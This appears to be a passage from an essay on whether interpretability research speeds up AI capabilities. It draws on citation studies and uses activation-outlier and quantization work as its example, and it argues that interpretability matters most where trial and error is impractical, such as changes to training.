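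Interpretability looks more influential when judged by cit counts than by the nine methods. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside the field that a citation database marks as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of them propose new methods. This is good evidence that the findings reach people who develop methods, but not that those people needed them. For example, Geva's work influenced CALM, but CALM's best confidence measure doesn't use it. Orgad and colleagues interpret the same study as showing that interpretability's influence is mainly conceptual.

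Another commenter on the case study argued that any advance in interpretability will mostly serve capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. But someone else pointed out that if a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, one more way hardly helps, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem can help a lot. Cheaper inference looks like a goal with many ways to reach it. By the end of 2022, engineers could separate outliers, rescale them, leave activations in 16 bits or use 8-bit floating point. If the BERT studies had stayed private, Bondarenko and colleagues would most likely have found the outliers anyway, and Dettmers would still have had a failing 8-bit model to investigate.

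This could change if trial and error becomes impractical. A commenter on the 2023 post reported the argument that as models grow, researchers will be less able to try out modifications and may turn to interpretability for ideas. For finished models, there is little sign of this so far. Quantizing even a very large model with GPTQ takes hours, and the simplest search for layers to delete takes minutes, so an engineer can test an idea without knowing why it should work. Trial and error is harder for changes to training, because a developer can't train a frontier model twenty times to see which kind of attention produces the fewest outliers. An explanation that narrows the choice to one or two designs is far more useful there, and research on why outliers form has produced such explanations since 2023.
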